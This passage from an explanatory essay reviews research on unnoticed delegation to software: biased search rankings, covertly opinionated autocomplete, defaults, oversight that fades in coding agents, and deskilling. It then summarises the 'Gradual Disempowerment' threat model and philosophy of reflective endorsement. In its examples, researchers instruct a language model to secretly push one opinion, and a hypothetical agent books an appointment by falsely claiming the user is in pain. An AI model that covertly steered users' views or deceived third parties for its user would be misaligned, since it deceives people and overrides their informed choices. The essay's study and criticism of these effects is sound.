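Noticing the bias in the search ranking did not protect people. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0 per cent among the 120 people who mentioned the bias, compared with 36.3 per cent among those who did not, though with such a small group the difference could easily be chance. Epstein and Robertson suggest that some people trust the order so much that they take a biased ranking as a sign that the candidate is better. Careful readers may also be more likely both to notice the bias and to absorb the one-sided pages at the top. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it did not randomly assign who noticed the bias.

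Rankings have also changed opinions on other subjects. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method for three questions, including whether AI is useful or dangerous, and excluded people with strong views. Support for the favoured opinion rose by 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 per cent. On the AI question, 31 more people out of 246 supported it. The researchers did not disguise the bias in that experiment, and 38.2 per cent noticed it.

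How many people notice a bias therefore depends heavily on how well it is hidden. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports the same for lists of videos. Disguising the bias reduced the share of people who showed awareness of it from 33.0 to 14.6 per cent, while the increase in votes grew from 51.5 to 65.6 per cent.

These experiments are good evidence that a ranking can influence undecided people who don't notice it, but much weaker evidence about real elections. The participants saw an extreme order, usually on a subject they knew little about, and gave their opinions minutes later. In the national experiment, people who said they knew the candidates well moved about half as much as the others. Most of the evidence also comes from one research group. *The Multiple Platforms Effect* is, by its own count, the 13th study in the series.

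### Warnings on search results

If the bias influenced people because they were unaware of it, telling them about it should have removed that influence. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* with 3,600 people, using search results about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, candidates in Britain's 2015 election. Some people saw a banner above the results stating which candidate the ranking favoured. Others saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured.

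| Warning | Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | Showed awareness | Increase among those who did | Increase among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 8.1% | 67.9% | 36.8% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 23.4% | 15.9% | 13.3% |

The banner stated the bias outright, but fewer than a quarter of the people who saw it mentioned bias afterwards. The banner still reduced the ranking's influence on people who never mentioned bias, from 36.8 to 23.6 per cent, so many of them must have read it and taken it into account. They may not have reported being bothered by something the search engine had openly told them.

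Labels worked better than the banner alone, perhaps because they put the information next to the choice it concerned. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower results, particularly around the 16th, where the pages began to favour the other candidate. The banner alone did not significantly change which results were opened, so it seems to have worked mainly by making people discount what they read.

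More people moved away from the favoured candidate with labels than without a warning. Some may have been reacting against the attempt to influence them rather than weighing both sides, so a smaller total shift doesn't necessarily mean that people judged the candidates better.

Only alternating the results between the two candidates eliminated the effect. Alternating them removed the bias from the ranking, so searchers did not need to know about it or watch for it. This is practical for two candidates and 30 pages that someone has already rated, but a search for the best treatment for back pain has no obvious pair of sides to alternate.

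### Biased help with writing

Autocomplete can influence what people write and what they think afterwards. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with hidden instructions to favour one side.

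People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good, and those whose assistant opposed it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience can't fully explain this, because participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and the assistant influenced even those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

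In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of the people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant had an effect of similar size in the other direction. Both effects were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small by the usual standards of psychology.

Few participants thought the assistant was biased, although 86 per cent of its complete sentences supported the side the researchers had chosen. People evidently find bias harder to see when it matches their own opinion. Only 10 per cent of participants who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed.

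Participants could also say whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument. About 34 per cent of those who agreed with it and 20 per cent of those who disagreed said that it had. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of its influence. That is plausible, but the numbers don't prove it. The assistant that favoured social media raised the share of people who called social media good by 10 percentage points, which is less than the share who reported some influence, so many of those who denied any influence may have been right. Some may have shifted their views slightly without changing their answer, but the experiment provides no way to identify them.

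A later study by several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, measured some people's opinions in advance (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those who saw autocomplete suggestions in favour of testing ended up almost half a point closer to that position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The effect appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words.

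Another group in that experiment read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. The list had less effect than the suggestions, so new information can't be the whole explanation. People may infer their opinions from what they write, or adjust them to match the text. The suggested arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish these explanations.

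The second experiment included 1,097 people, who gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people who had AI help moved towards the positions in its suggestions, while those of the unaided writers did not. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

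Some participants in the second experiment were warned about the software's bias before they wrote, and others were told immediately afterwards. Neither disclosure reduced the shift in their opinions. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the opinions may have drifted back within days, or repeated use may have a larger effect than a single essay.

Differences in the warnings and the tasks may explain why a warning helped people searching but not people writing. The search banner stayed on the screen and named the favoured candidate, whereas the autocomplete warnings came before or after the task. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear alongside the suggestions to work. A searcher who sees a warning can also scroll down to pages that support the other side, but a writer who rejects a suggestion has already read it.

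A warning may also work better when people can check the answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants classified images of invented tissue samples with help from a biased AI system, and warnings about its errors made them less likely to adopt its bias. They could compare the AI's answer with the image, while someone writing about the death penalty has no image to check. No experiment has compared these kinds of task directly, so this explanation is still a guess.

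### When not noticing is the point

People often want software so that they can stop paying attention. Suppose Ruth's spam filter catches 30 messages a day and she needs two seconds to judge each one. Checking them all would take a minute a day, or about six hours a year. If the only real message she found in a year was a reminder from her dentist, she would have been better off not checking. The six hours could be worthwhile for a plumber who might find a new customer in the folder.

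This justifies ignoring the software, but it doesn't justify being unaware that it exists. Ruth has to learn only once that her mail provider filters messages, and then she knows where to look when an expected email doesn't arrive. Someone who has never heard of the filter saves no more time than Ruth does, and either waits longer for the email or decides that the sender was rude.

The defence is weaker still when software changes someone's opinion. A spam filter that works well without being noticed does what its owner would have done herself, whereas an unnoticed bias in an autocomplete tool leads some people to a view they would not otherwise have held. The biased tool may save typing, but an unbiased one could save just as much.

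### When ignorance matters

Failing to notice a decision matters when the person would have chosen otherwise. Ruth loses nothing by not knowing how her phone selected the two notifications on her screen if she would have picked the same ones. But a message from her sister, who needs a lift at eight, may be among the notifications folded out of view, and then Ruth has lost something even if the selection is excellent on most days.

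Not noticing a decision also matters when it keeps the person from contesting the result. If a fraud filter refuses Ruth's card payment, she sees the refusal at once and can call the bank, even if she has never heard of fraud filters. She can't contest a post's absence from her feed unless she knows that the post existed, that software left it out, and where to object. The Facebook users who blamed their friends knew only that something was missing, and any complaint they made would have gone to the wrong person.

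Even people who agree with most of the software's choices need to be able to contest a result, because their circumstances change. A filter that rightly hides recruiters' messages this year will harm its user next year if she is looking for a job, and she can correct it only if she finds out what it is doing.

Software's influence on opinions is hard to notice because people may be unable to say whether they would have reached a different view without it. Someone who has written an essay with a biased assistant may sincerely say that it expresses her own view, and be right, even if the assistant changed that view. Researchers can find that the assistant changed some people's answers by comparing them with those of unaided writers, but they can't tell from this whether it changed hers.

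Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind both autocomplete studies, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. This gives him a record of what he believed beforehand, much like the one researchers have in the strict test for automation bias. Writing first takes little extra effort for an essay on the death penalty, but if Ruth typed her two-word reply to a colleague first, she would have no use for the suggestion.

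## How delegation grows step by step

Ruth came to leave most of her morning to software without ever deciding to. Her phone came with its notifications already sorted, she kept her navigation app because it usually got her to work on time, and she tried an AI agent because one had saved a colleague an afternoon. As far as she could tell, each step saved her more effort than its errors created. Neither she nor anyone else compared the whole arrangement with how she used to do things.

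Delegation can grow step by step because people leave defaults alone, check software less as it keeps being right, and get out of practice at the tasks they hand over. Once enough other people have switched to software, the alternatives may also disappear.

### Defaults that stay in place

*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes a company whose new employees could join a retirement plan. When the plan was preselected, 86 per cent joined, compared with 50 per cent when they had to sign up themselves. The paper also describes an organ donation study in which 82 per cent of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default and 42 per cent when it was not. Another group had to pick an option before continuing, a design called active choice, and 79 per cent chose to donate.

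The active-choice group is the best indication of what people wanted, because nobody had picked an answer for them. Only 21 per cent of that group declined to donate, but 58 per cent of people ended up as non-donors when that was the default. A company therefore can't conclude that users like a setting just because most of them have left it alone.

Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, covering 73,675 participants. Columbia Business School summarises the result as a shift of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, or 27 per cent in choices between two options. The 27 per cent seems to mean percentage points. If so, when people are evenly split between two options, about 63 in 100 choose an option if it is preselected and about 37 if the other one is.

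The results behind that average vary widely. Only 46 of the 58 studies found a positive effect, according to Research Live's *New frontiers*, and White notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. People also undo defaults that they notice and dislike. In 2016, Dutch politicians proposed registering citizens as organ donors unless they opted out. Before the bill became law, opt-outs rose to 40 times the number in previous months, and some came from people who had earlier agreed to donate. But the bill was national news, while few people hear about a new setting in their mail app.

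Software defaults can also expand to cover more decisions. Suppose Ruth installed a mail app that only sorted her messages, and an update later turned on suggested replies for everyone. By leaving the settings alone, she now delegates a decision that the app didn't offer to make when she chose it.

### When checking stops

A small model shows how people who pay attention at first can end up not checking, without anyone being careless.

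Suppose an AI system writes the answer key for each of Ruth's homework sheets. Checking a key takes her one minute. If a key is wrong, 30 pupils each spend two minutes looking for a mistake they didn't make, which wastes an hour in total. The pupils assume the key is right, so Ruth never hears about it. If she values their time as much as her own, the earlier test for whether checking is worthwhile can be written as

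p × L > c

where p is the error rate she believes the system has, L is the loss from an error (60 minutes) and c is the cost of checking (1 minute). Checking is worthwhile as long as she believes that more than one key in 60 is wrong.

Ruth has to estimate p from experience. A standard rule, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace, is to estimate it as 1/(n + 2) after n tasks without an error. That gives a half before she has seen any keys, a tenth after eight correct ones and a sixtieth after 58. At that point, she can expect a check to save exactly the minute it takes. If she checks the 59th key and it is also correct, she stops checking.

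Now suppose the system is wrong 3 per cent of the time. A check then saves an average of 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 minutes and takes only one, so Ruth ought to continue. But the chance of seeing no error in 59 keys is 0.97^59, or about 17 per cent. About one teacher in six would therefore see no errors by luck and reasonably, but mistakenly, stop checking at this point.

The others find at least one error and keep checking for longer. With one error in n tasks, the rule puts the error rate at 2/(n + 2), which keeps them checking until about the 119th key. Some have a lucky run later and stop then. In all, about 27 per cent eventually stop checking.

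Once Ruth stops, she loses 0.8 minutes per key on average and has no way to find out, because her checks were her only source of evidence. A visible failure, such as a pupil's complaint, would help only if it came early. A complaint about the 60th key would raise Ruth's estimate to 2/62 and make checking worthwhile again. But if she counts every unchecked key as correct and the first complaint comes at the 300th, her estimate would be 2/302. A check would then seem to save only 0.4 minutes, so she would carry on without checking.

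Ruth would be right to stop checking if the system were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, because a check would take one minute and save an average of 0.6 minutes. About 55 per cent of people using that system would see 59 correct keys in a row, so a run that long is weak evidence about which of the two systems she has.

People may stop checking sooner than the model predicts. The students in the flight simulator believed that their aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time, and still missed many events it didn't announce. The model also assumes that people reconsider when the stakes change. If Ruth started using the system for exams, where an error might take up ten hours, she should check nearly 600 keys before stopping, but her habit from the homework sheets may carry over.

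### Approving what a coding agent does

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs, and by default the user has to approve each action. Experienced users waive this approval more often than new ones. According to Anthropic data reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them.

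In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may be changing a default that never suited them. Part of the rise could also come from people who distrust the agent giving up before their 750th session, which would raise the average even if nobody's habits changed.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a difference in how they supervise, with beginners approving each step in advance and experienced users watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may well be an improvement, since people can approve steps without reading them. But stepping in works only for mistakes that are noticeable while the agent is running, and the number of interruptions can't be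 used to tell how many mistakes users missed.

Anthropic also argues that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. If so, the growth in automatic approval may be a reasonable response to the evidence. However, Anthropic sells the agent, and a model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to go unchecked.

### Getting out of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers who automate most of a job leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when the machine fails. The operator no longer practises during ordinary work, and so faces the rarest and most difficult cases with little recent experience. Bainbridge concluded that the operator needs more training than before, even though the machine does most of the work.

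Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. Much of the recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera while software marks suspicious growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly use such software perform without it.

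*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a comparison of examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The margin of error for the six-point drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

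Something other than AI may still have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after doctors began using the software. Busier doctors may miss more. The patients may also have differed between the two periods, since only 648 of those 1,382 were examined without AI.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

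| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six more experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. Six of the 13 doctors did worse than before, five did better and two stayed about the same. That is roughly what one would expect if AI had no lasting effect on skill.

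The timing may explain why the two studies disagree. The doctors in Budzyń and colleagues' study were still using AI in other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the decline may be temporary. If so, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors who are used to software pointing things out may search less thoroughly for a while, then recover once they know they are working without it.

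The Norwegian study can't rule out a real loss of skill, though. The less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, and what they learned in that time could have masked a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in the examinations they later performed than doctors who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

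### Satellite navigation and memory for places

Driving with GPS is closer to everyday delegation. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Dahmani and Bohbot asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal how many hours they had used satellite navigation over their lifetimes. The drivers then had to find objects in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees, and later drew a map of one maze from memory.

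Drivers with more hours of satellite navigation drew poorer maps and noticed fewer landmarks. The correlations were weak, at −0.22 for the maps and −0.26 for the landmarks. Hours of use account for about 5 per cent of the variation in map scores, and were not significantly related to several other measures, such as how quickly people learned the mazes.

About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime declined more steeply at map drawing, with a correlation of −0.52. This is better evidence than a single test because it compares people with their earlier selves, but the sample is very small.

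People with a poor sense of direction might also use navigation more, which would produce the same pattern even if the device did no harm. Dahmani and Bohbot reply that heavy users did not rate their own sense of direction lower than other drivers rated theirs. That reply depends on people being good judges of their own ability, and in this study they were not. Drivers who rated their sense of direction highly did slightly worse on one test of memory for places, and no better in the other maze.

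### Which studies can show cause

To find out whether software causes a loss of skill, researchers would have to assign people at random to use it or not. They could give half the drivers in a study a navigation app for a year and the other half paper maps, then test everyone without either. None of these studies of doctors and drivers did this. A before-and-after comparison can show that skill changed, but it can't separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. A correlation at one moment doesn't show whether the software use or the weaker skill came first.

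Defaults are easier to study than skill loss because a researcher can randomly preselect different options for different people and compare their choices minutes later. Losing a skill may take years, and few people would agree to give up their navigation app for that long. In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) noted that there was still little research on how using GPS relates to finding one's way without it.

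### Do lost skills matter?

People have given up many skills without regret. Few drivers miss using paper maps, and hardly anyone calculates square roots by hand. If a tool is nearly always available and usually right, people may value the time they save on practice more than the skill.

A lost skill matters more when people need it to check the tool. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (2026), a commentary on using AI to extract data from studies, Macnamara warns that relying on AI may leave people less skilled even when they work without it, and therefore worse at detecting its errors. The commentary has no new data and cites earlier work by Macnamara and colleagues for the claim.

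Suppose Macnamara is right, and Ruth gets so out of practice at the exercises that she needs two minutes to check a key instead of one. In the checking model, with an error rate of 3 per cent, a check still saves only 1.8 minutes, which is now less than it takes. She would then be right to stop checking, even if she knew the true error rate. She might have been better off staying in practice, but she never faced that choice, because her skill faded while she was making sensible decisions about individual keys.

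Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, reported something similar at a German university. Over six months, the share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52.4 to 95.7 per cent, and participants became less confident that they could verify its answers to difficult problems. But each survey had only 21 to 36 participants, some people joined or left during the study, and there was no comparison group. The change may reflect different people or greater familiarity with the tools instead of a loss of ability.

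### When other people switch

Even someone who checks everything and keeps their skills up can lose the option of doing without software. Suppose a dental practice pays a receptionist £100 a day to answer the phone, and 50 patients call each day, so each call costs £2. If 45 of them start booking through AI agents, the remaining five calls cost £20 each, and the practice closes the phone line. The 45 only wanted to save themselves a call, and some may have liked having the phone as a backup. The other five now have to use software too.

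Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect delegation to AI to grow widely. As more of culture and social life passes through AI systems, people who don't use them miss more. People may come to need AI to access some parts of culture, much as most now need a lawyer to deal with a court.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment. If people expect software to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to train them. Fewer people can then do the task, which makes automating it more attractive. The expectation can therefore reduce human skill before the software is good enough to replace it. This is plausible, but they support it mostly by argument, and there is much less direct evidence for it than for the effect of defaults.

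### From individual habits to society

Kulveit and colleagues extend the pattern to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power.

The argument starts from the claim that governments, economies and other large systems now serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. Because societies have also produced slavery and genocide, the claim about the past is only that people have had some influence over these systems and that those which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

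Kulveit and colleagues write that people keep that influence by acting deliberately, as when they vote or choose what to buy, and by being needed as workers and thinkers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy and pay for work about 60 per cent. A person can buy coffee because many people earn a living by supplying it, and because she earns money by doing something useful herself. Kulveit and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell how much of people's influence depends on being needed, since no society has ever done without human labour.

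If AI takes over most of that work, people lose influence. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Countries with large oil revenues are a partial test, because their governments also depend less on taxing people's work. Several give their citizens little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Existing institutions may therefore protect people for a long time even when a state needs their labour less.

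Next, Kulveit and colleagues point out that some systems already reward results that are bad for people, and that AI could pursue those rewards more effectively. A feed that earns money from attention is a familiar example. This premise is the closest to everyday delegation, since companies already use software to increase engagement. But companies can change what they reward, as YouTube did when it stopped ranking videos by clicks because that had favoured deceptive ones.

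The fifth premise is that these systems affect one another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws can make them richer still. A failure in one system would then be harder to correct through another. But the connections can also work in the opposite direction, as when voters who lose their jobs elect a government that restricts the companies.

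If this continues for long enough, people become disempowered in one of two ways that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps on a state income, but have little say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities such as food and energy, because AI systems outbid them for land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own goals.

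Competition is supposed to keep the process going. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, so even managers who dislike the trend have a reason to follow it. Like the dental patients, each manager responds sensibly to a situation the others created.

Everyday delegation plays only a small part in this argument. Kulveit and colleagues say that people still make most economic decisions, and that recommendation software and similar systems account for a small share. Ruth can let an agent choose her headphones and still keep her salary and her vote. The research on defaults and checking suggests that people may not notice a gradual loss of control, but it provides no evidence that the economy will stop depending on people.

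Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the effects that speed the process up. In their scenario, society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but new technology has often caused conflict. People also act on what they expect to happen. Bank customers who expect their bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to take away their influence may organise against it long before it does. Jedlička therefore expects AI's progress to branch, reverse or change suddenly.

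This objection weakens the claim that the outcome is likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answer that the companies profiting from it would use their growing wealth to influence the governments that people would turn to for help.

There is also evidence that people take decisions back after a visible failure or an unwelcome change. Many of the Dutch citizens opted out, and people in the forecasting experiments lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be harder to react to, because incomes could rise while people's influence declined. Ruth's use of the answer keys was similar in that nothing appeared to go wrong.

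But a society has more ways to check than Ruth does. Statisticians publish labour's share of national income. Unions and opposition parties would easily notice a fall from 60 to 40 per cent, well before people's work became worthless. They would still need enough bargaining power to respond, and strikes lose much of their force once employers can manage without the strikers.

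## What it means to endorse a delegation on reflection

A person endorses a delegation on reflection if she would approve of it when informed about it, free to refuse it and given time to think. Ruth never asked herself whether she approved of leaving her answer keys unchecked, or of letting software handle her notifications and her route to work. If she had, she might have approved of all three.

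Endorsement on reflection is a judgement, often one that Ruth has never had occasion to make. It is easy to confuse with consent and satisfaction, which are simpler for companies to record. Consent is an act, such as tapping "I agree" below terms that hardly anyone reads, and people can consent to arrangements they would reject if they understood them. Satisfaction is a feeling about results, and Ruth may be satisfied with her feed because she doesn't know what it leaves out.

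### Conditions for a considered answer

To be informed, Ruth needs the facts that could change her answer: that software is deciding, what standard it applies, roughly how often it is wrong, what she would have instead, and who profits. She doesn't need to understand neural networks. She may also need to take these facts in fully. *On the limits of idealized values* gives the example of Denny, who knows that a $10,000 donation to a malaria charity would probably save several lives but is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would want to donate. Similarly, Ruth may know that she spends 50 minutes an evening on her feed but not have worked out that this is about 300 hours a year.

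She also needs a real alternative. When the imaginary dental practice closed its phone line, five patients who preferred to call had to book through software. They may now say they are content with it, but they have no other option. Whether they endorse the arrangement depends on whether they would still use the software if the practice answered the phone.

Time to think matters partly because people's judgements vary with their state. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a field experiment in which workers chose a snack to eat a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, though it would arrive at the same time either way. Someone who has a few days to decide on a delegation can consider it both when she is tired and when she is rested, and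 notice whether her answer changes.

Finally, she has to judge the delegation rather than one lucky or unlucky result. Suppose her navigation app saves her 5 minutes on 19 days out of 20, and on the other day sends her into a jam that delays her by 30. Over the 20 days she saves 95 − 30 = 65 minutes. She may be angry at the app that evening, but if she knew these figures, she would probably keep using it.

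Ruth rarely meets all these conditions, so the standard usually concerns what she would say if she did.

### Outcome, process, goal and policy

Ruth can endorse the outcome of a delegation and still object to the process. Her AI agent booked the dentist for Thursday at four, and she endorses that outcome if the time suits her. But if the agent got the slot by falsely telling the practice that she was in pain, she would object to how it was booked, and might even cancel an appointment she was glad to have.

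She could also object to the goal. The agent may have looked for the earliest slot when she cared more about seeing her usual dentist. This mismatch can go unnoticed for years if her usual dentist happens to have the earliest slot, because she gets the appointment she wants and has no reason to wonder how the agent chose it.

The policy is her general practice of letting an agent make her appointments. She might endorse it even after the agent books an inconvenient time on a Thursday, because it usually does well and she can rebook. She might also reject it after a long run of perfect bookings, because she would rather the company behind the agent not know about her dental care.

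To endorse a delegation on reflection is to endorse the policy of handing over that kind of decision, knowing how the decisions are made and what goal they serve. Outcomes are evidence about the policy, but a single outcome is weak evidence.

### Approving of one's own desires

Philosophers usually discuss endorsement as part of autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own life. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy, ethical* defines people as autonomous if they can assess their basic desires and values, revise them when they see reason to, and act on those they endorse.

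Harry Frankfurt supplied much of the vocabulary for reflective endorsement in 1971. Ruth has a first-order desire when she wants to keep scrolling, and a second-order desire when she wants to have, or be rid of, another desire. *Frankfurt's Theory* describes his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it. A second-order volition goes further, because it is a wish for a particular desire to lead a person to act. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone who has desires but no wish about which of them to act on.

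The distinction matters for any software that learns from behaviour. If Ruth scrolls until midnight while wishing she would stop, her viewing time reflects her desire to keep scrolling but not her wish to resist it. A feed that ranks posts by viewing time will therefore treat her as a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of her desires she acts on.

Frankfurt's account invites a regress. If a desire is not fully Ruth's own until she approves of it, her approval would seem to need a further approval, and so on without end. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts later theories by how they respond to this problem. Some rely on how a person's desires fit together, as Frankfurt did. Others, including those of Gerald Dworkin and John Christman, consider how the person came to approve of them.

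Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, summarises Dworkin's (1988) account of autonomy as two conditions. A person must identify with her desire after critical reflection, and nothing may have influenced that reflection in a way that makes its result alien to her. A hypnotist's subject who sincerely approves of her new craving for celery meets the first condition but not the second. Vice argues that someone can meet both and still lack autonomy.

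Christman was more interested in the history of the desire itself. According to Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy*, he required that the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Suppose Ruth has tapped "Sounds good!" so often that she now finds it tiresome to write anything longer to colleagues. If she had watched this preference develop over two years, she might have been dismayed and tried to stop it, or she might have accepted it because she thought her colleagues preferred short emails too. The condition suits unnoticed delegation well because it covers changes the person never observed.

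It is less certain that Ruth can answer the question. In *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman acknowledges that views like his appear to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. In *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, Wakeman cites psychological research indicating that people can't observe their own mental processes. Other people can supply some of this missing knowledge. If a researcher could show Ruth that suggested replies shorten people's emails over time, she could approve of or resent that effect without having to observe her own mind.

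### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) addressed the broader question of what is good for a person, but his approach also applies to delegation. In the central passage, quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), Railton imagines an ordinary person, A, and an improved version, A+, who knows himself and his circumstances completely and vividly and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to seek, given A's actual situation.

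In Railton's version, A+ advises A. Defining A's good as whatever A+ wants for himself would be simpler, but it would give absurd results. A Ruth who knew every road and the current traffic would have no use for a navigation app, but the real Ruth could still have good reason to keep hers. The well-informed Ruth, advising someone who doesn't know the roads, might well recommend the app.

Delegating a decision often makes sense because people lack the knowledge to make it well. A test based on what they would do for themselves if they had that knowledge would therefore count many sensible delegations as mistakes.

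### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a more practical test in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a way of presenting options, such as a default or a reminder, that steers people without taking any option away. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

Sunstein (2017) argues in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* that the test is straightforward when people already have a clear preference and the nudge helps them act on it. For example, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and he is glad of his doctor's text reminders. The test also works for people who know they have trouble with self-control. Joan, a student, wants to drink less, and manages it after learning how rarely most students at her university drink. But sometimes people have no clear preference beforehand, or the nudge changes their preference,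 and they would be content with more than one result. The test then rules out arrangements they would dislike afterwards, but may leave several others.

Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, points out that many people would rather leave decisions about health or retirement plans to an institution they trust, and might pay for the service. A company that forces them to pick an option overrides that preference, so requiring active choice can itself be paternalistic. But Sunstein also recognises that people learn and develop their own preferences and values by choosing, which can be a reason not to delegate.

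This defence covers a spam filter that Ruth never thinks about but would endorse if asked, though not a default that she would have wanted to choose herself.

### An argument from endorsement to respect

These ideas support an argument against some of the delegation that people don't notice:

1. A delegation respects a person only if she would endorse it on reflection.
2. There are unnoticed delegations that people would not endorse on reflection.
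3. Those delegations therefore fail to respect the people concerned.

The argument depends on the word "only" in its first premise. If the premise were merely that a delegation respects a person *if* she would endorse it, nothing would follow about the delegations she would reject, because they might respect her in some other way.

The first premise also needs a limit, because it is plausible only for decisions that are the person's own to make. A bank's fraud filter doesn't wrong a thief with a stolen card, even though he would not endorse it. The premise carries less weight when the person's decision affects others, as with a default route that saves fuel. Within that limit, the reasoning behind the premise is that a company settling a question for Ruth can hardly claim to act on her behalf if she would refuse the arrangement once she understood it.

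The writing assistants that researchers secretly instructed to favour one opinion are good evidence for the second premise. Even a writer who shared that opinion would probably prefer the assistant to present the case for it openly.

### Why should an imaginary adviser count?

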